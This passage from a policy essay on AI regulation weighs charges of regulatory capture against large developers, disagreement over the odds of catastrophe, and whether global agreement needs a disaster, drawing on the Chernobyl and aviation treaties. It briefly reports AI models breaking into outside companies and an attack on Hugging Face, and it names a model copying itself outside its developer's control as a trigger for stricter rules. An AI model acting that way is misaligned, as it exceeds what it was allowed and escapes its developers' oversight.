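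Faster disclosure of donors' names, including those of donors to political non-profits, would let voters see who is paying for an advertisement about AI. Stopping the spending would be much harder, because the Supreme Court treats independent election spending as protected speech.

### Whether large developers want to shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Critics think Amodei is doing this. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claims in its headline that his "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences, and would make models wait in long queues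 (Fortune (2026)).

Smaller developers make a similar complaint. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, responded to the larger companies' proposals with a blog post titled *Who gets to define the rules for AI*, which Pielemeier and colleagues cite as an example of pushback from competitors. The question is fair, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all published plans for governing AI, and Cohere was not among the six companies that signed the White House accord.

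Other critics object to the warnings themselves. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors answered the call for a pause by arguing that talk of imagined future catastrophes distracts people from harms AI companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Their argument is still a good reason to regulate present harms as well, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the warnings after a summer in which models broke into outside companies.

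We can't prove what a chief executive wants, but we can check who would pay under each plan by comparing three hypothetical companies. A start-up builds products on someone else's model. A challenger earns $300 million a year, spends $500 million a year on AI, and has trained a model using just over 10²⁶ operations. A giant has trained a similar model and has $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Rules | Start-up | Challenger | Giant |
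|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Nothing | Basic reports | Full duties |
| Anthropic's June framework | Nothing | Nothing | Full duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing | Safety framework and yearly compliance audit | The same, plus a licensed evaluator |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Nothing | Duties for systemic risk | The same |
| Microsoft's 2023 plan | Nothing | A licence | A licence |

The charge is mostly wrong for start-ups. It is more plausible for the challenger, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits, security and lawyers cost each company $10 million a year, the challenger would pay 3.3 percent of its revenue and the giant 0.05 percent. That is a real disadvantage, although $10 million is only 2 percent of what the challenger already spends on AI. Anthropic's own June framework would exempt the challenger completely, which suggests the plan was not meant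 to shut it out.

The suspicion is stronger when a leading company asks everyone to slow down. Karpf points out that when Amodei did so, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market.

Amodei answers that rules should burden small companies as little as possible, a point Lawfare says he makes repeatedly. In August he wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that critics should make that point "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". This is candid, but it doesn't give competitors a reason to trust a law that Anthropic helped to draft. Publishing drafts from the start would, because smaller companies could then object in time. Anthropic's October bill became public only because somebody leaked it. Legislators could also base audit fees on revenue.

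### The same facts and very different odds

People would still disagree about some things even if they all trusted one another's motives. Amodei sees the attack on Hugging Face as a warning of something much worse. Someone else could accept every detail of the incident but stress that the damage was small and that OpenAI can build better test environments. They disagree about what will happen in 2027, and more facts about the July incident will not settle that.

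The Forecasting Research Institute examined this kind of disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It paid 22 people, some very worried about AI and the others sceptical, to work through each other's arguments for weeks. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group changed its estimate much. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and expected one of the best candidates to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Because the group was small, was chosen for its disagreements, and met before the incidents of 2026, the study provides little evidence of how common each view is, but it does show that intelligent people can study the same material carefully and still disagree widely.

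A rough calculation shows how this affects policy. Suppose that delaying a new generation of models by six months would cost $200 billion in lost benefits and cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. On the worried group's estimate, the delay reduces the risk by two percentage points, which is worth $2 trillion, or ten times its cost. On the sceptics' estimate, the same delay is worth only $12 billion, far less than its cost. The two sides would therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every other number. With these figures, the delay is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 2 percent.

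The two sides therefore disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent will want developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, as under Microsoft's licensing plan. A sceptic will want officials to show that it is dangerous, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. Tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, so whoever bears the burden will often lose, and people's views on procedure largely depend on how likely they think the risk is. Chatham House adds that developers have commercial reasons to withhold evidence, and that international agreements need a shared assessment of risk.

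That last point seems too strong, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. Suppose better incident reporting cost companies $10 million a year until 2100, or about $750 million in total, and cut the risk by only one part in a hundred. The reduction would be worth $1.2 billion even on the sceptics' estimate. Governments could start with measures like this, whose benefits exceed their costs even on that estimate. They could also agree in advance to adopt stricter measures if certain evidence appeared, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control, without first agreeing how likely that is.

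### Whether agreement needs a disaster

Chatham House thinks removing obstacles one by one may not be enough to produce global rules. It argues that governments will act together quickly only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore. A visible disaster can shorten negotiations and weaken the people who would normally block a deal. One of its examples is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986, which it says led to binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

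The dates partly support this. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders and one on helping each other in an emergency. The reporting treaty took effect about a month later.

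But the negotiators had earlier work to build on. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, and the disaster persuaded governments to make much of their content binding. Rules on reactor safety itself took far longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties for a dangerous plant.

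Aviation is a partial counterexample, because no crash forced countries to agree. In 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, which set up the international system for civil aviation, mainly because they expected air travel to grow after the war. But all of them stood to gain from flights that could cross borders safely, whereas the leading countries would have to give something up under a limit on AI development. A crisis may matter more for agreements that require such concessions.

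Judging by Chernobyl, an AI disaster would most likely lead to a duty to share information, and sooner if someone had already drafted it. The US–China incident channel is a start, but it creates no such duty. Chatham House recommends drafting treaty texts in advance, agreeing on unacceptable risks, and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

Waiting for a disaster to prompt agreement would be dangerous. Governments could trace Chernobyl's radiation to the reactor, but they might not know who had released a pathogen or launched an AI-run cyberattack, and could blame each other instead of cooperating. Chatham House itself treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. A large enough AI disaster might also leave no time for a treaty, whereas the voluntary guidelines that preceded the treaties signed after Chernobyl took governments very little effort to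 write.
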